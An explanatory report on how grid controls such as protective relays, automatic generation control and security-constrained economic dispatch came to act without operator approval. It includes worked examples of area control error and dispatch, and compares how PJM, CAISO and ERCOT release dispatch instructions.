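# From advisory tools to automatic authority in grid operations

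## What does it mean for a grid control to act without an operator's approval?

Operators in control rooms switch power lines in and out and order generators to start or stop. Automatic equipment also changes the grid, some of it within thousandths of a second, without anyone approving the individual action. Protective relays disconnect damaged lines, and automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. A remedial action scheme responds to a predefined condition with a predefined step, such as disconnecting generators.

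The same control rooms now use machine-learning software, but most of it only forecasts, ranks or recommends, and an operator decides how to act. Utilities and regulators may one day let such software act by itself. The older controls are the obvious precedent, but they vary a good deal in how fast they must act and how much they leave to people.

### Balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply whatever customers draw, plus what the network loses as heat, at the moment it is used. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply runs short. North America has four large networks, or interconnections (Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec), and within each one the generators turn in step. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American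 Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, compares an interconnection to a single large machine. Frequency is the speed of that machine, normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz).

A frequency meter in one city shows whether supply and demand balance across the whole interconnection, but not where an imbalance arose. To locate the imbalance, each area computes its area control error (ACE), a figure in megawatts that combines the frequency error with the difference between the area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours.

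Small mismatches between supply and demand happen constantly. Large ones usually occur when a generator trips, or disconnects suddenly, which NERC treats as a daily event. A sudden loss of demand also creates a mismatch, but it pushes frequency up instead of down. Utility Dive reported that a transmission fault in February 2025 led data centres in the Eastern Interconnection to drop 1.8 gigawatts of demand.

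When a large generator trips, the heavy rotors of the remaining machines respond first, slowing down and giving up some of their stored energy to the grid. This effect is called inertia, and the more of it there is, the more slowly frequency falls. Solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and have no such inertia, though their controls can imitate it. Governors respond next. These are devices on individual generators that work much like cruise control in a car. Each measures the local frequency and raises its machine's output in proportion to the drop. Engineers call this proportion "droop", and it lets thousands of machines share the work without communicating. Motors also help a little because they draw less power when they turn more slowly.

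Governors stop frequency from falling further but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control (AGC) does that by computing the area control error (ACE) and sending signals to selected generators until the error is gone. Operators then rebuild the reserves the event used up so the grid is ready for the next one.

In Texas, the fall in frequency stops within the first six seconds, according to the *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* from Texas RE, which monitors reliability there. Frequency must stay at or above 59.3 Hz even after the loss of 2,750 megawatts (MW). It then stabilises over the rest of the first minute. The ACE must recover within 15 minutes, and in 2025 it took 5.0 minutes on average. Primary response that year averaged 2,127 MW for each 0.1 Hz of deviation, about five times the required 412 MW. At that rate, losing a 1,000 MW unit leaves frequency only about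 0.05 Hz low once the governors have responded.

If frequency keeps falling despite all this, relays start to disconnect blocks of customers. In North America, this under-frequency load shedding begins before frequency drops to 59 Hz, to keep power stations from tripping to protect themselves, which would make the shortage worse. It is about the most drastic action a grid control can take, and no operator has to approve it.

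### Where there is time to ask

The table sets typical times beside the question of whether a person could approve each action.

| Control | Typical time | Could a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | About 5 milliseconds to identify a fault; a few 60 Hz cycles (17 milliseconds each) to clear it | No |
| Governors | Seconds, up to about a minute | No |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency crosses a threshold | No |
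| AGC | New measurements every 2 to 6 seconds; correction over 1 to 10 minutes | Not in practice |
| Computed dispatch | A new solution usually every 5 minutes | Yes |
| Operator decisions | Minutes to hours | A person makes them |

The controls in the first three rows act without approval because they must act faster than an operator could respond. A short circuit destroys equipment if it lasts, and clearing it slowly on a long high-voltage line can also throw generators out of step. Most remedial action schemes also have to act too quickly to wait for approval.

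Automatic generation control (AGC) is a less clear case. An operator could read and approve one signal, but signals typically refresh every four seconds, or 900 times an hour, day and night, and approvals given at that pace would mean very little. Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), the optimisation that finds the cheapest generator outputs within the network's limits, produces a new answer about twelve times an hour, which leaves a person time to look at it. So if dispatch instructions go out without anyone approving each one, lack of time cannot be the whole reason. This makes dispatch the more useful precedent for machine learning, whose advice mostly concerns decisions on the same scale of minutes to hours.

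According to a 2021 white paper from the U.S. Department of Energy, most existing controls fall at one of two extremes. Fast controls are local and use measurements from only one place. Controls that cover the wider grid run from a control centre and are generally "slow, open loop, and involve humans", where open loop means that the computed result is not sent straight back to the equipment. AGC is the main exception. The split arose because long-distance communication was too slow and unreliable for fast control.

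If a control centre lost all contact with its power stations, the stations would hold their last set-points and their governors would go on sharing changes in load. This gives the grid a fallback, but the risk would grow the longer contact was lost. Faster measurements and communications now make it feasible to build controls that act quickly across a wide area. According to the Department of Energy paper, the hardest part is still likely to be designing the controls, which must behave properly in conditions that no one has met before.

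### The control room and the contingency rule

People still do most of the work in the control room. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a small amount of automation, such as automatic generation control (AGC), but says operators otherwise act by giving spoken instructions to field crews and other control centres. Some equipment responds to remote commands, and a crew drives out to operate the rest with a hand crank.

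The operators' main instrument is the energy management system (EMS). Its lowest layer, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects thousands of measurements every few seconds and sends commands to equipment in the field. Some of those measurements will be late, missing or wrong, so a program called the state estimator calculates the voltages across the network that best fit all the measurements and the laws of circuits. The other programs in the EMS use that estimate.

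The most important of these is contingency analysis. A contingency is the loss of one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The basic rule of grid operation, known as "n−1", is that the grid must survive the loss of any one of its n elements. The software removes each element from its model in turn, calculates the resulting flows, and lists the cases in which something would exceed its limit. It also tests some credible double losses, such as two lines on the same tower. A single run for a territory the size of the Western Interconnection can cover more than 9,000 cases.

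Anderson and colleagues give an example from a training model. Three parallel lines join two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. Nothing is overloaded, but if either line failed, the other would have to carry roughly 140% of its limit. Relays would trip it, and its flow would move to other lines that might trip in turn. The operator can estimate the overload mentally, and the software calculates it as 34.8% by solving the whole network. By either figure, the grid already breaches the rule, and the operator has to change something now, even though no customer has lost power.

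Slow human control is possible because a grid that can withstand the next loss gives its operators some minutes to prepare for the one after. Current standards, which followed the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five minutes. Where a breach could lead to instability or cascading outages, operators must clear it within a set time, usually 15 minutes. They first try free measures, such as switching a capacitor or a line. Then they pay to move generators off their cheapest outputs, and if that fails they cut off customers. Approval is still part of the usual workflow, in which the operator tests a plan and submits it to a higher control centre for review before carrying it out.

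That higher centre belongs to a reliability coordinator, which monitors a whole region and can give binding directions. North America has 18 of them. Below the coordinators are about 180 transmission operators, which run the lines and substations, and roughly 100 balancing authorities, each of which balances generation, load and scheduled exchange within one area. In much of the United States, an independent system operator (ISO), such as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs a region's grid and wholesale market without owning the power stations or the lines. An ISO often holds several of these roles.

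NERC drafts the standards that bind all of them and monitors compliance. In the United States, a standard becomes mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, for example, covers each balancing authority's share of the frequency response an interconnection needs and includes the 59.3 Hz floor in Texas.

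### Degrees of authority

A control can have more or less authority over the grid, and five steps are enough to describe the range.

| Step | Who chooses the action | Who releases it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Operator | Operator | Operator, by doing nothing |
| Recommend | Software proposes, operator chooses | Operator, by issuing the command | Operator, by ignoring the advice |
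| Act after approval | Software | Operator, by approving | Operator, by refusing |
| Act unless vetoed | Software | Software, when a waiting time ends | Operator, during the waiting time |
| Act within limits | Software, or engineers in advance | Software, at once | Operator, by switching the function off or changing its limits |

Software on the first three steps is advisory, so nothing on the grid changes until a person acts. Software on the last two steps has automatic authority, meaning it may change the grid without an operator approving each action.

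People who call a control "automatic" may have any one of these columns in mind. Engineers set a protective relay to open a particular breaker, perhaps years ago. The relay opens it when its measurements cross the setting, and nobody can stop it in five milliseconds. With AGC, the software computes each correction from a formula that engineers wrote and sends it out at once, but an operator who dislikes the result can suspend the function. A remedial action scheme may also need arming, meaning someone or something enables it in advance, so a person may be able to decide whether it is active that day but not approve the action when it happens. In all three cases, people approved a rule and the conditions for its use, but gave up approval of each individual action.

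Human factors researchers have long used scales like this. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which could be automated to a different degree. They meant the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, later questioned whether such frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex systems. The doubt seems fair, and the five steps here are only a vocabulary. Placing a tool on the third step identifies who presses the button, but not whether that person has thought about the decision.

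If a learned model chose grid actions, engineers could approve its training, its test results and the limits around it, but not a written rule like the one a relay or automatic generation control (AGC) follows. With a programmed rule, an engineer writes down the condition and the response, so a colleague can read the rule and work out what it will do in a case that has never occurred. A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers come from a training procedure, which adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of recorded or simulated examples. People can seldom work out from those numbers what the model will do in a new case, so they have to rely mainly on tests.

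NERC's November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations uses a shorter scale than the table, with three modes called decision support, co-pilot and active control. Decision support covers display and recommendation, co-pilot fits best with action after approval, and active control corresponds to the last two steps in the table, where software releases its own actions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support, in which software offers operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so that they can decide faster.

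The boundary between decision support and automatic control depends as much on how a model is connected to other systems as on the model itself. A learned forecast of demand is decision support when it is only shown to an operator. If the same forecast feeds a dispatch program whose instructions go out unreviewed, it helps to change the output of power stations, even though nobody has given the forecast itself that authority.

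## How did automatic generation control gain authority over generators?

Early dispatchers balanced supply and demand by hand, using telephones, mechanical devices, hand-drawn charts and their own experience, according to *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025). In *Historical approach to speed and tie-line control* (1953), Robert Brandt recalled that until the late 1920s frequency was often half a cycle per second away from normal. In Texas today, a drop of that size would take frequency most of the way from 60 Hz to the 59.3 Hz floor.

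Electric clocks gave utilities one reason to control frequency more closely. The clocks counted the grid's cycles, so a lasting frequency error made them run fast or slow. The inventor Henry Warren supplied power stations with a master clock that had two hands, one driven by the grid and the other by an accurate pendulum. According to a history in IEEE Spectrum, an operator only had to check that the hands moved together. That was enough for a company running its own isolated system, but not once companies connected their systems with tie lines, the transmission lines that join one area to another.

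### From one frequency station to many areas

Once systems were connected, a low frequency reading no longer showed a dispatcher which system was short of generation. Some early automatic schemes had one master station hold frequency constant for all of them. That station had to respond to every change in demand on any system, and unscheduled power flowed to and from it over the tie lines. The opposite scheme, in which an area holds its tie-line flow constant and ignores frequency, has a worse flaw. When a neighbour loses a generator, the area's governors raise output and extra power flows across the tie line to the neighbour. The controller detects this as an unscheduled export and cuts generation to stop it.

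Brandt, an engineer at the New England Power Company, wanted a controller that used both frequency and tie-line load. In *Theoretical Approach to Speed and Tie Line Control* (1947), he examined the master-station method and one other scheme and found both inadequate. He preferred "load biased frequency control", for which equipment was already on sale. Under it, each section of an interconnection would normally handle only its own load changes, however fast or slow its generators were. In *Interconnected system load-frequency control* (1949), the General Electric engineers Dimond and Lunge also saw the industry moving from controlling frequency alone to controlling both frequency and tie-line load. They reasoned that tie lines had limited capacity and that the stations under automatic control were unevenly spread geographically.

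Simpson-Porco (2020) writes in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control* that Nathan Cohn arrived at the same principle independently of Brandt, and dates its successful use from the late 1940s. Cohn joined the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup in 1927 and stayed for 48 years, according to Bloor's *Nathan Cohn*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering. Iowa State University's lecture notes, *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, mistakenly place him at General Electric.

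Cohn's method is called net interchange tie-line bias control. Each area adds up the flows on all its tie lines, compares the total with its schedule, and adjusts the difference for the frequency error. Using the total matters because physics, not contracts, determines how power divides among parallel paths. In an example from the Iowa State notes, area 1 has agreed to send 100 MW to area 2 and 50 MW to area 3. The meters show 120 MW and 30 MW, because 20 MW of the power for area 3 travels through area 2. A controller on each line would act on two errors of 20 MW, but Cohn's controller makes no correction because the net export is 150 MW, as scheduled.

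In a survey for IEEE Spectrum (1965), Cohn called the method "universally accepted" and reported that all 88 control areas in the country's largest interconnection had the equipment. His employer sold such equipment, so his praise for its performance should carry somewhat less weight, but he also listed faults, including slow responses in some areas and poor telemetry.

In the rest of the survey, utilities disagreed sharply about letting computers run power stations, and complained of high costs, laborious programming and unreliable sensors. One company had begun with fully automatic start-up and shutdown, but had since retreated to "a more comfortable position" in which operators did most of the switching. Tie-line bias control was much easier to accept because it needed just a frequency reading, the tie-line flows and a little arithmetic, and each utility's controller moved only that utility's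 own generators. Voluntary committees of operating staff reviewed the performance of the whole interconnection and wrote guides for it.

In 1965, almost all controllers were analog machines, which computed with continuously varying electrical signals. Digital computers entered generation control through economic dispatch, the calculation of how to divide the load among generators at the lowest cost. Commonly, the computer sent its results to an analog console, which controlled the generators. If the computer failed or was needed for other work, the console kept regulating on a schedule that staff had set by hand. A few utilities already let the computer control generators directly, though Cohn expected them to keep an analog standby for a while. Julie Cohn and colleagues date the end of the industry's move from analog to digital control to the mid-1980s. By then the control law was decades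 old, and utilities had changed the machine that ran it without also having to accept a new principle.

### How the area control error finds the area at fault

Leaving out a small correction for metering error, the formula for the area control error (ACE) is:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

- NI_A is the actual net interchange, the sum of the flows on all the area's tie lines in megawatts. Power leaving the area counts as positive.
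- NI_S is the scheduled net interchange, also in megawatts.
- F_A is the actual frequency and F_S the scheduled frequency, normally 60 Hz.
- B is the frequency bias, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. By convention it is negative, because an area's generators produce more when frequency falls.
- The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

A negative ACE means the area is generating too little. NERC describes the bias term as each area's obligation to supply the interconnection with extra power, in proportion to the area's size, when frequency is low. Texas and Quebec each have a single balancing authority, so they only need to control frequency.

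Suppose two areas make up an interconnection, each with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz that matches how its generators and loads respond. One area loses 40 MW of generation. The combined response is 200 MW per 0.1 Hz, so frequency settles 0.02 Hz low, at 59.98 Hz. Each area supplies 20 MW of the response, and the neighbour's 20 MW crosses the tie line.

For the area that lost the generation, the interchange term is −20 MW. The frequency term is −10 × (−100) × (−0.02), which is also −20 MW, so its ACE is −40 MW, equal to the generation it lost. The neighbour has an interchange term of +20 MW and the same frequency term of −20 MW, so its ACE is zero. Its governors continue to respond to the low frequency, but its AGC sends its generators no correction. The area that lost the generation raises its output by 40 MW, which returns frequency to 60 Hz and the tie-line flow to schedule.

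The two controllers divide the work this way without exchanging messages. Each utility could keep control of its own power stations and still do its share for the interconnection, which probably made the scheme much easier to accept than a central controller would have been.

The same design does not protect the neighbour if the other area fails to act. The neighbour's ACE stays at zero, so it takes no further action and keeps exporting an unscheduled 20 MW. Frequency stays at 59.98 Hz, and electric clocks across the interconnection lose 1.2 seconds an hour.

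### One cycle, from meter to steam valve

An automatic generation control (AGC) cycle begins when the control centre collects the tie-line flows and the frequency. Neighbouring areas share an agreed meter on each tie line, so they work from the same figure. The software computes the area control error (ACE) and smooths it, because demand fluctuates constantly and responding to every change would wear out valves for no benefit.

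Next the software accumulates the error over time, a method called integral control. In the simplest version that Simpson-Porco analyses, the total correction changes at a rate equal to minus the ACE divided by a time constant. Published time constants range from 30 to 200 seconds. With an ACE of −40 MW and a time constant of 80 seconds, the correction grows at first by 0.5 MW a second, or 2 MW in a four-second cycle.

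The software then divides the correction among the units on control, using participation factors that add up to one and usually reflect the cost of extra output. If two units have factors of 0.75 and 0.25, a 2 MW correction becomes 1.5 MW for the first and 0.5 MW for the second. The software adds these amounts to the output that economic dispatch has assigned. Some plants receive pulses that mean "raise" or "lower", and others receive a new target in megawatts. Either way, the signal changes the setting of the unit's governor, which opens or closes a steam valve or water gate.

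The next scan measures the effect. As the new output arrives, ACE shrinks and the steps get smaller. If the units followed perfectly, they would cover about 63% of the 40 MW in 80 seconds and 95% in four minutes, but real units lag behind this.

AGC has to be much slower than the governors. Engineers know the fast behaviour of generators and loads only roughly, and measuring and sending data adds delay. Simpson-Porco explains that an AGC loop fast enough to interact with the governors could therefore become unstable. A faster loop would also have little benefit, since AGC is meant to rebalance the area smoothly between one economic dispatch and the next.

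### What limits AGC, and what happens when it fails

AGC can only move the units that operators and plant staff have put on control, and only within each unit's limits. A steam unit can change its output by only so many megawatts a minute, and once it reaches the top of its regulating range, further "raise" signals have no effect. When all the units on control have reached their limits, AGC can't reduce the ACE any further, and an operator has to start another generator, buy power or take some other step.

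Bad data is a harder problem because AGC can act on a false number. The software usually pauses, leaving generators at their last settings, when a key measurement goes missing or ACE jumps to an implausible value, but it may not catch a plausible error. If ACE froze at a false −40 MW in the example above, AGC would add 30 MW of unneeded generation in the first minute and keep adding more until the units reached their limits or somebody stopped it. Because the drift is slow, a person has some chance to notice it.

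Sharing a meter helps keep a metering error from affecting frequency. Suppose the meter between the two areas reads 50 MW too high in the direction of the second area. The first area's controller registers a false export and cuts 50 MW, while the second's registers a false import and adds 50 MW. The tie line carries the wrong amount, but total generation still matches demand and frequency is unaffected. If each area had its own meter and only the first one was wrong, the two controllers would settle at a frequency 0.025 Hz too low. Electric clocks would lose 1.5 seconds an hour until someone found the fault.

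AGC failed at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy on 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Both computers that ran the higher functions of the company's energy management system (EMS) went down, and the ACE calculation stopped twice that afternoon, for about 15 minutes each time. A backup controller took over for part of the first gap. For the rest of the time, FirstEnergy's generators received no signals to correct the balance. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found no apparent harm from the AGC failure. The failure of the alarm software was far more serious, because operators did not learn that they were losing transmission lines.

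That is only one case, and a grid can withstand an interruption of AGC more easily than an AGC that keeps sending wrong signals. During an interruption, governors keep working, and so do the controllers in the interconnection's many other areas.

NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* requires a balancing authority to collect the inputs to area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds and to flag missing or invalid measurements for its operators. If it cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes in a row, it must notify its reliability coordinator.

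### Judging the results instead of the signals

For decades, voluntary committees checked how well each area was regulating. This worked only as long as areas cared what the committees thought. In 1975, the utilities' national committee reported that control performance had deteriorated. An area that corrected its errors slowly saved some effort, while its neighbours' generators covered the difference.

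The current rules are mandatory. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-001-2* has two tests, and neither involves anyone approving an AGC signal. Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1) measures an area's performance over 12 months. For each minute, it divides the area's average ACE by −10B and multiplies the result by the frequency error. The product is positive if the area's error was pushing frequency further from its target and negative if it was helping to correct it.

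If the area that lost 40 MW stays in that condition for a full minute, dividing −40 by 1,000 gives −0.04, and multiplying that by −0.02 gives 0.0008. The Eastern Interconnection's benchmark is 0.018 Hz squared, or 0.000324, so the area's product is about 2.47 times the benchmark. The score is two minus that ratio, expressed as a percentage, or about −47% for the minute. The neighbour, with an ACE of zero, scores 200%. An area passes if its average over the 12 months is at least 100%, so it can pass despite an occasional bad minute, but not if bad minutes are frequent.

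The second test is the Balancing Authority ACE Limit, which catches large errors that a yearly average could hide. The limit gets tighter as frequency moves away from its target. For an area with the bias in the example, the limit would be about −146 MW at 59.98 Hz and about −73 MW at 59.96 Hz. An area breaks the rule only if it stays beyond the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. FERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015), which approved the standard, listed this link to frequency as one of the standard's improvements.

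Half an hour is long enough for an operator to find out why ACE is wrong and respond. Control room staff remain responsible for the result, even though they never see most of the signals that produce it.

### The dispute over frequency bias

In the worked example, B was assumed to match the area's real response to frequency. Engineers have argued about that setting since the beginning, and in 1947 Brandt was already considering the effect of errors in it. The next table repeats the example with different settings in both areas. The real response stays at 100 MW per 0.1 Hz, so frequency still settles at 59.98 Hz before AGC acts.

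| B, in MW per 0.1 Hz | ACE of the area that lost 40 MW | ACE of its neighbour | What the neighbour's AGC does first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 MW | +20 MW | Cuts generation and cancels its governors' help |
| −50 | −30 MW | +10 MW | Cuts generation and withdraws part of the help |
| −100 | −40 MW | 0 | Nothing |
| −200 | −60 MW | −20 MW | Adds generation that it will later have to remove |

Nathan Cohn recommended the setting in the third row, where B equals the natural response. Most of the literature and the industry's standards follow Cohn, and add that too large a B is better than too small a one. As the table shows, too small a bias makes the neighbour withdraw help while frequency is still low, whereas too large a bias only makes it help more than it needs to.

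Nobody knows the right value precisely, because an area's response changes with the season, the mix of loads, the size of the disturbance and which generators are running. Many governors also do not respond to small frequency changes. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *On Area Control Errors, Area Injection Errors, and Textbook Automatic Generation Control*, notes that some balancing authorities set B at 10% of peak load per hertz instead of estimating the response. For an area with a peak of 10,000 MW, that gives the 100 MW per 0.1 Hz in the example. In the Eastern Interconnection, this practice reportedly makes the bias about twice the real response, as in the last row of the table.

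Cohn's static argument for the rule compared the grid before a disturbance with the grid after the governors had settled, as the worked example does. It left out how the areas' controllers would affect one another in between. Academic engineers later searched for a better setting by simulating these interactions, but their answers depended heavily on which grid they modeled, which caused decades of confusion.

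Simpson-Porco's stability analysis appeared about 70 years after utilities had started using AGC. He had found no earlier analysis that covered the dynamics of a whole interconnection under AGC. He assumed that AGC acts slowly enough for the governors to settle before it has moved far, which let him leave out most of the detail that had led to conflicting results in the simulations. He then proved that the usual forms of AGC are stable for any positive bias setting in each area. When every area has brought its ACE to zero, frequency and interchange are back on schedule, even if every bias setting is wrong. A poor setting does make generators move unnecessarily before then. With some caveats, his analysis also supports the old preference for a bias that is too large.

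The proof assumes that every area has enough spare generation to cover its own loss, and its model omits the dead zone in which governors ignore small changes. Within those limits, it explains how utilities could run AGC for so long with a setting they knew was inaccurate. They had come to trust the control through use, and it tolerated enough error for that to work.

Simpson-Porco found a mistake in a common textbook version of AGC. This version adds a measurement of how far each generator's output differs from its command, and so counts the governors' response twice. In his simulation of two areas with four generators, a 60 MW rise in demand in one area made the other area's AGC respond too, even with the frequency bias B set to the recommended value.

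He proposed replacing most of the bias term with direct measurements of generator output. When he set the bias at twice its proper value, the ordinary controllers disturbed each other noticeably and the new version did not. With the bias set correctly and governors that ignored small changes, the improvement was slight. Researchers have proposed many other advanced replacements for AGC, but utilities seem to have adopted very few. A 1978 paper argued that such designs were unlikely to do much better than ordinary AGC, and Simpson-Porco thinks that judgement has held up.

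## How did computed dispatch come to direct power plants?

Automatic generation control (AGC) makes small corrections to the lowest-cost outputs that economic dispatch has already assigned to power plants. Dispatchers used to work out those outputs with cost tables and slide rules. In the large American markets a computer now calculates them, and system operators differ on whether a person has to release the results to the plants.

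### The equal-incremental-cost rule

In one early approach, dispatchers loaded the most efficient plant first, up to the output at which it ran best, and then moved on to the next most efficient. NPTEL's engineering course notes, *Economic Operation of Power Systems*, explain that this failed to minimise the total cost. Dispatchers needed to compare plants by incremental or marginal cost, the cost of one more megawatt-hour at a plant's present output, rather than by overall efficiency. The online notes *Economic Dispatch* credit Steinberg and Smith with formalising this rule in a 1943 book, after decades in which utility operators had worked by intuition.

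Suppose unit 1 has a marginal cost of 20 + 0.04P1 dollars per megawatt-hour and unit 2 has one of 25 + 0.02P2, where P1 and P2 are their outputs in megawatts. The load is 500 MW. Unit 1 starts out cheaper, so a dispatcher might give it 300 MW and leave 200 MW to unit 2. Their marginal costs would then be $32 and $29, and moving one megawatt from unit 1 to unit 2 would save almost $3 an hour. Further moves keep saving money until the two marginal costs are equal:

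20 + 0.04P1 = 25 + 0.02(500 − P1)

The solution is 250 MW from each unit, at a marginal cost of $30.

If the line from unit 1 can carry only 200 MW, unit 2 has to produce 300 MW, and the marginal costs become $28 for unit 1 and $31 for unit 2. The 50 MW that unit 1 no longer produces would have cost an average of $29 per megawatt-hour, or $1,450 an hour. Replacing it with power from unit 2 costs an average of $30.50, or $1,525 an hour, so the limit adds $75 an hour. One more megawatt of line capacity would save roughly $3 an hour, the difference between the two marginal costs.

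### From slide rules to network models

With two units this takes a minute on paper. A utility with a dozen stations had to repeat the calculation whenever the load changed and allow for the power each station's lines lost as heat. *Perpetually Laborious Computing Electric Power Transmission Before the Electronic Computer* describes a literature in which most articles from before the 1940s open by citing a crisis of computing labour, even though the people doing the calculations had slide rules and many other, more elaborate instruments.

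Analog dispatch computers took over much of this work. One patented design, the *Electric power transmission computer*, had a separate computing section for each generating station. Each section represented the station's incremental production cost and the incremental cost of its line losses. Engineers could solve the equations for a range of loads and plot the correct dispatch for each. *The economic dispatch computer* (Hamilton and Osterle, 1958) reported that West Penn Power put a dispatch computer it had developed with Westinghouse into service in February 1957. The computer stood in the Charleroi, Pennsylvania, office where dispatchers had for years divided the load among the generators of three companies.

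Manufacturers offered digital computers by the mid-1950s, but these were slow and had little memory. Power companies kept using analog computers for economic dispatch for many years, according to Julie Cohn's *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems*.

Two events of the 1960s helped change that. The blackout of November 1965 cut power to 30 million people in eight states and Ontario, and utilities began ordering control centres that could run contingency analysis. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration, published a much faster way to calculate the flows in a network. Most points on a grid connect to only a few others, so the matrix that describes the grid is almost all zeros. In a test network with 25,000 connection points described by Cohn and colleagues, 99.986% of the entries are zero. Tinney's method avoided storing the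 zeros or multiplying by them.

Once a control-room computer could solve the whole network, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) became possible. The 200 MW limit in the worked example is the simplest kind of network constraint. The last big change came in the 1990s, when Congress and several states opened generation to competition and independent system operators took over dispatch in many regions. Their software minimises the cost of competing owners' offers, whereas a utility's computer had minimised the utility's own fuel bill.

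### One run of SCED

PJM, the system operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, described its version of SCED in a filing to federal regulators (PJM 2020). Each run calculates outputs for a time about ten minutes ahead, rounded up to the next five-minute mark. For example, a run that starts at 11:02 calculates outputs for 11:15.

The software first needs a forecast of the load at 11:15, which may come from a machine-learning model. It also needs each generator's current output, because a unit that can raise its output by 5 MW a minute can add only 50 MW in ten minutes. PJM takes the current output from the state estimator. It considered using each unit's previous instruction instead, but generators do not follow instructions exactly. Trouble with a coal mill, warm river water or ice on a turbine blade can keep a unit from reaching its instructed output.

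A plant's owner submits an offer, which is a curve of prices for increasing amounts of output, and the system operator fills any gaps. Under ERCOT's market protocols (2026), if the owner of a conventional plant submits a fixed schedule with no prices, the software prices output up to the schedule at about minus $250 per megawatt-hour and output above it at about the market's price cap. This strongly favours keeping the plant at the output its owner scheduled.

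Contingency analysis supplies the network limits. If losing one line would overload another, the software limits the flow that would follow the loss. It usually treats that flow as a weighted sum of the generators' outputs, which keeps the problem close to linear and quick to solve. When a predicted overload approaches 98% of the line's emergency rating, ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) still has the operator check that the software has defined the contingency correctly for the current state of the grid and that field measurements roughly match the modeled flow.

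The optimisation then searches for the cheapest set of outputs that meets the forecast load, stays within every limit and leaves enough generation in reserve. It produces a megawatt target for each unit, called a base point, and a price for each location. The price is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour there, including the effects of congestion and losses. PJM runs a separate program to calculate the prices. In the worked example, with all the load on unit 2's side of the line, the price is $31 there and $28 at unit 1.

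### When the software has no usable answer

Suppose unit 2 in the example could produce at most 280 MW. Unit 1 can still send only 200 MW, so no dispatch serves a load of 500 MW. Market software usually lets the solution violate a constraint at a very high penalty price. Here it returns a dispatch of 480 MW, a shortage of 20 MW and a price spike, and people have to make up the shortage. ERCOT's stakeholders endorsed a rule that lets the control room manually release contingency reserves after repeated violations of the power balance constraint, according to RTO Insider's *security constrained economic dispatch (SCED)* news page. In Australia, AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) provides for a re-run when dispatch is over-constrained.

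The program can also fail outright. In procedures that took effect in September 2026, ERCOT (2026) tells the operator to try running SCED by hand. If 425 seconds pass without a new solution, emergency base points take over automatically and block any further SCED results from reaching the plants. (The operator's display shows this setting as 125 seconds because the code adds another 300.) The operator can then raise or lower the total to control frequency. If SCED is still running but bad input data makes its results wrong, the operator has to recognise the problem and activate the emergency base points manually.

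The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has a similar sequence for runs that fail because of bad data or a fault in the network model or the optimisation. CAISO's *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024) directs the dispatcher to use a simpler manual dispatch program first, and then to issue individual instructions if it does not give the desired result.

When a state estimator fails, generators can hold their last instructions, but staff can no longer confirm that the grid would survive the next loss. ERCOT's operators and support engineers have 15 minutes from the last good solution to get it working before they start notifying others. They must also find another way to carry out the required half-hourly assessments. Nuclear plants get a specific warning. At CAISO, the state estimator can also serve as a backup, since dispatchers can ask for the market software to start from its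 figures if the energy management system (EMS) is not working properly.

### Who releases the instructions

The three system operators' documents describe three different arrangements, which fall on three different steps of the scale of authority.

| System operator | What the person does | Closest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Approves one solution for each five-minute target | Act after approval |
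| CAISO | Reviews instructions, and can abort them before a countdown ends | Act unless vetoed |
| ERCOT | Checks that SCED has solved and that the result is reasonable | Act within limits |

ERCOT gives its software the most freedom. Its real-time desk manual (ERCOT, 2025) requires the operator to monitor SCED and take over if it fails, but does not list approving each solution as a duty. *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (ERCOT, 2006), an early design paper, describes base points passing from SCED to the frequency control software and then to the companies that represent the plants.

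CAISO's procedure makes the dispatcher responsible for reviewing instructions and allowing them to go out. *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event*, a presentation by a CAISO executive (Traweek, 2017), mentions a review countdown and an abort button that works only until the countdown ends. If the dispatcher did nothing, the instructions would have gone out without explicit approval.

In 2020, PJM's software produced several solutions for different scenarios, and a dispatcher had to approve one before anything was sent out. Tariff language from PJM (2022) still required approval for each target time. If a failure prevents approval, the last approved solution may stay in force.

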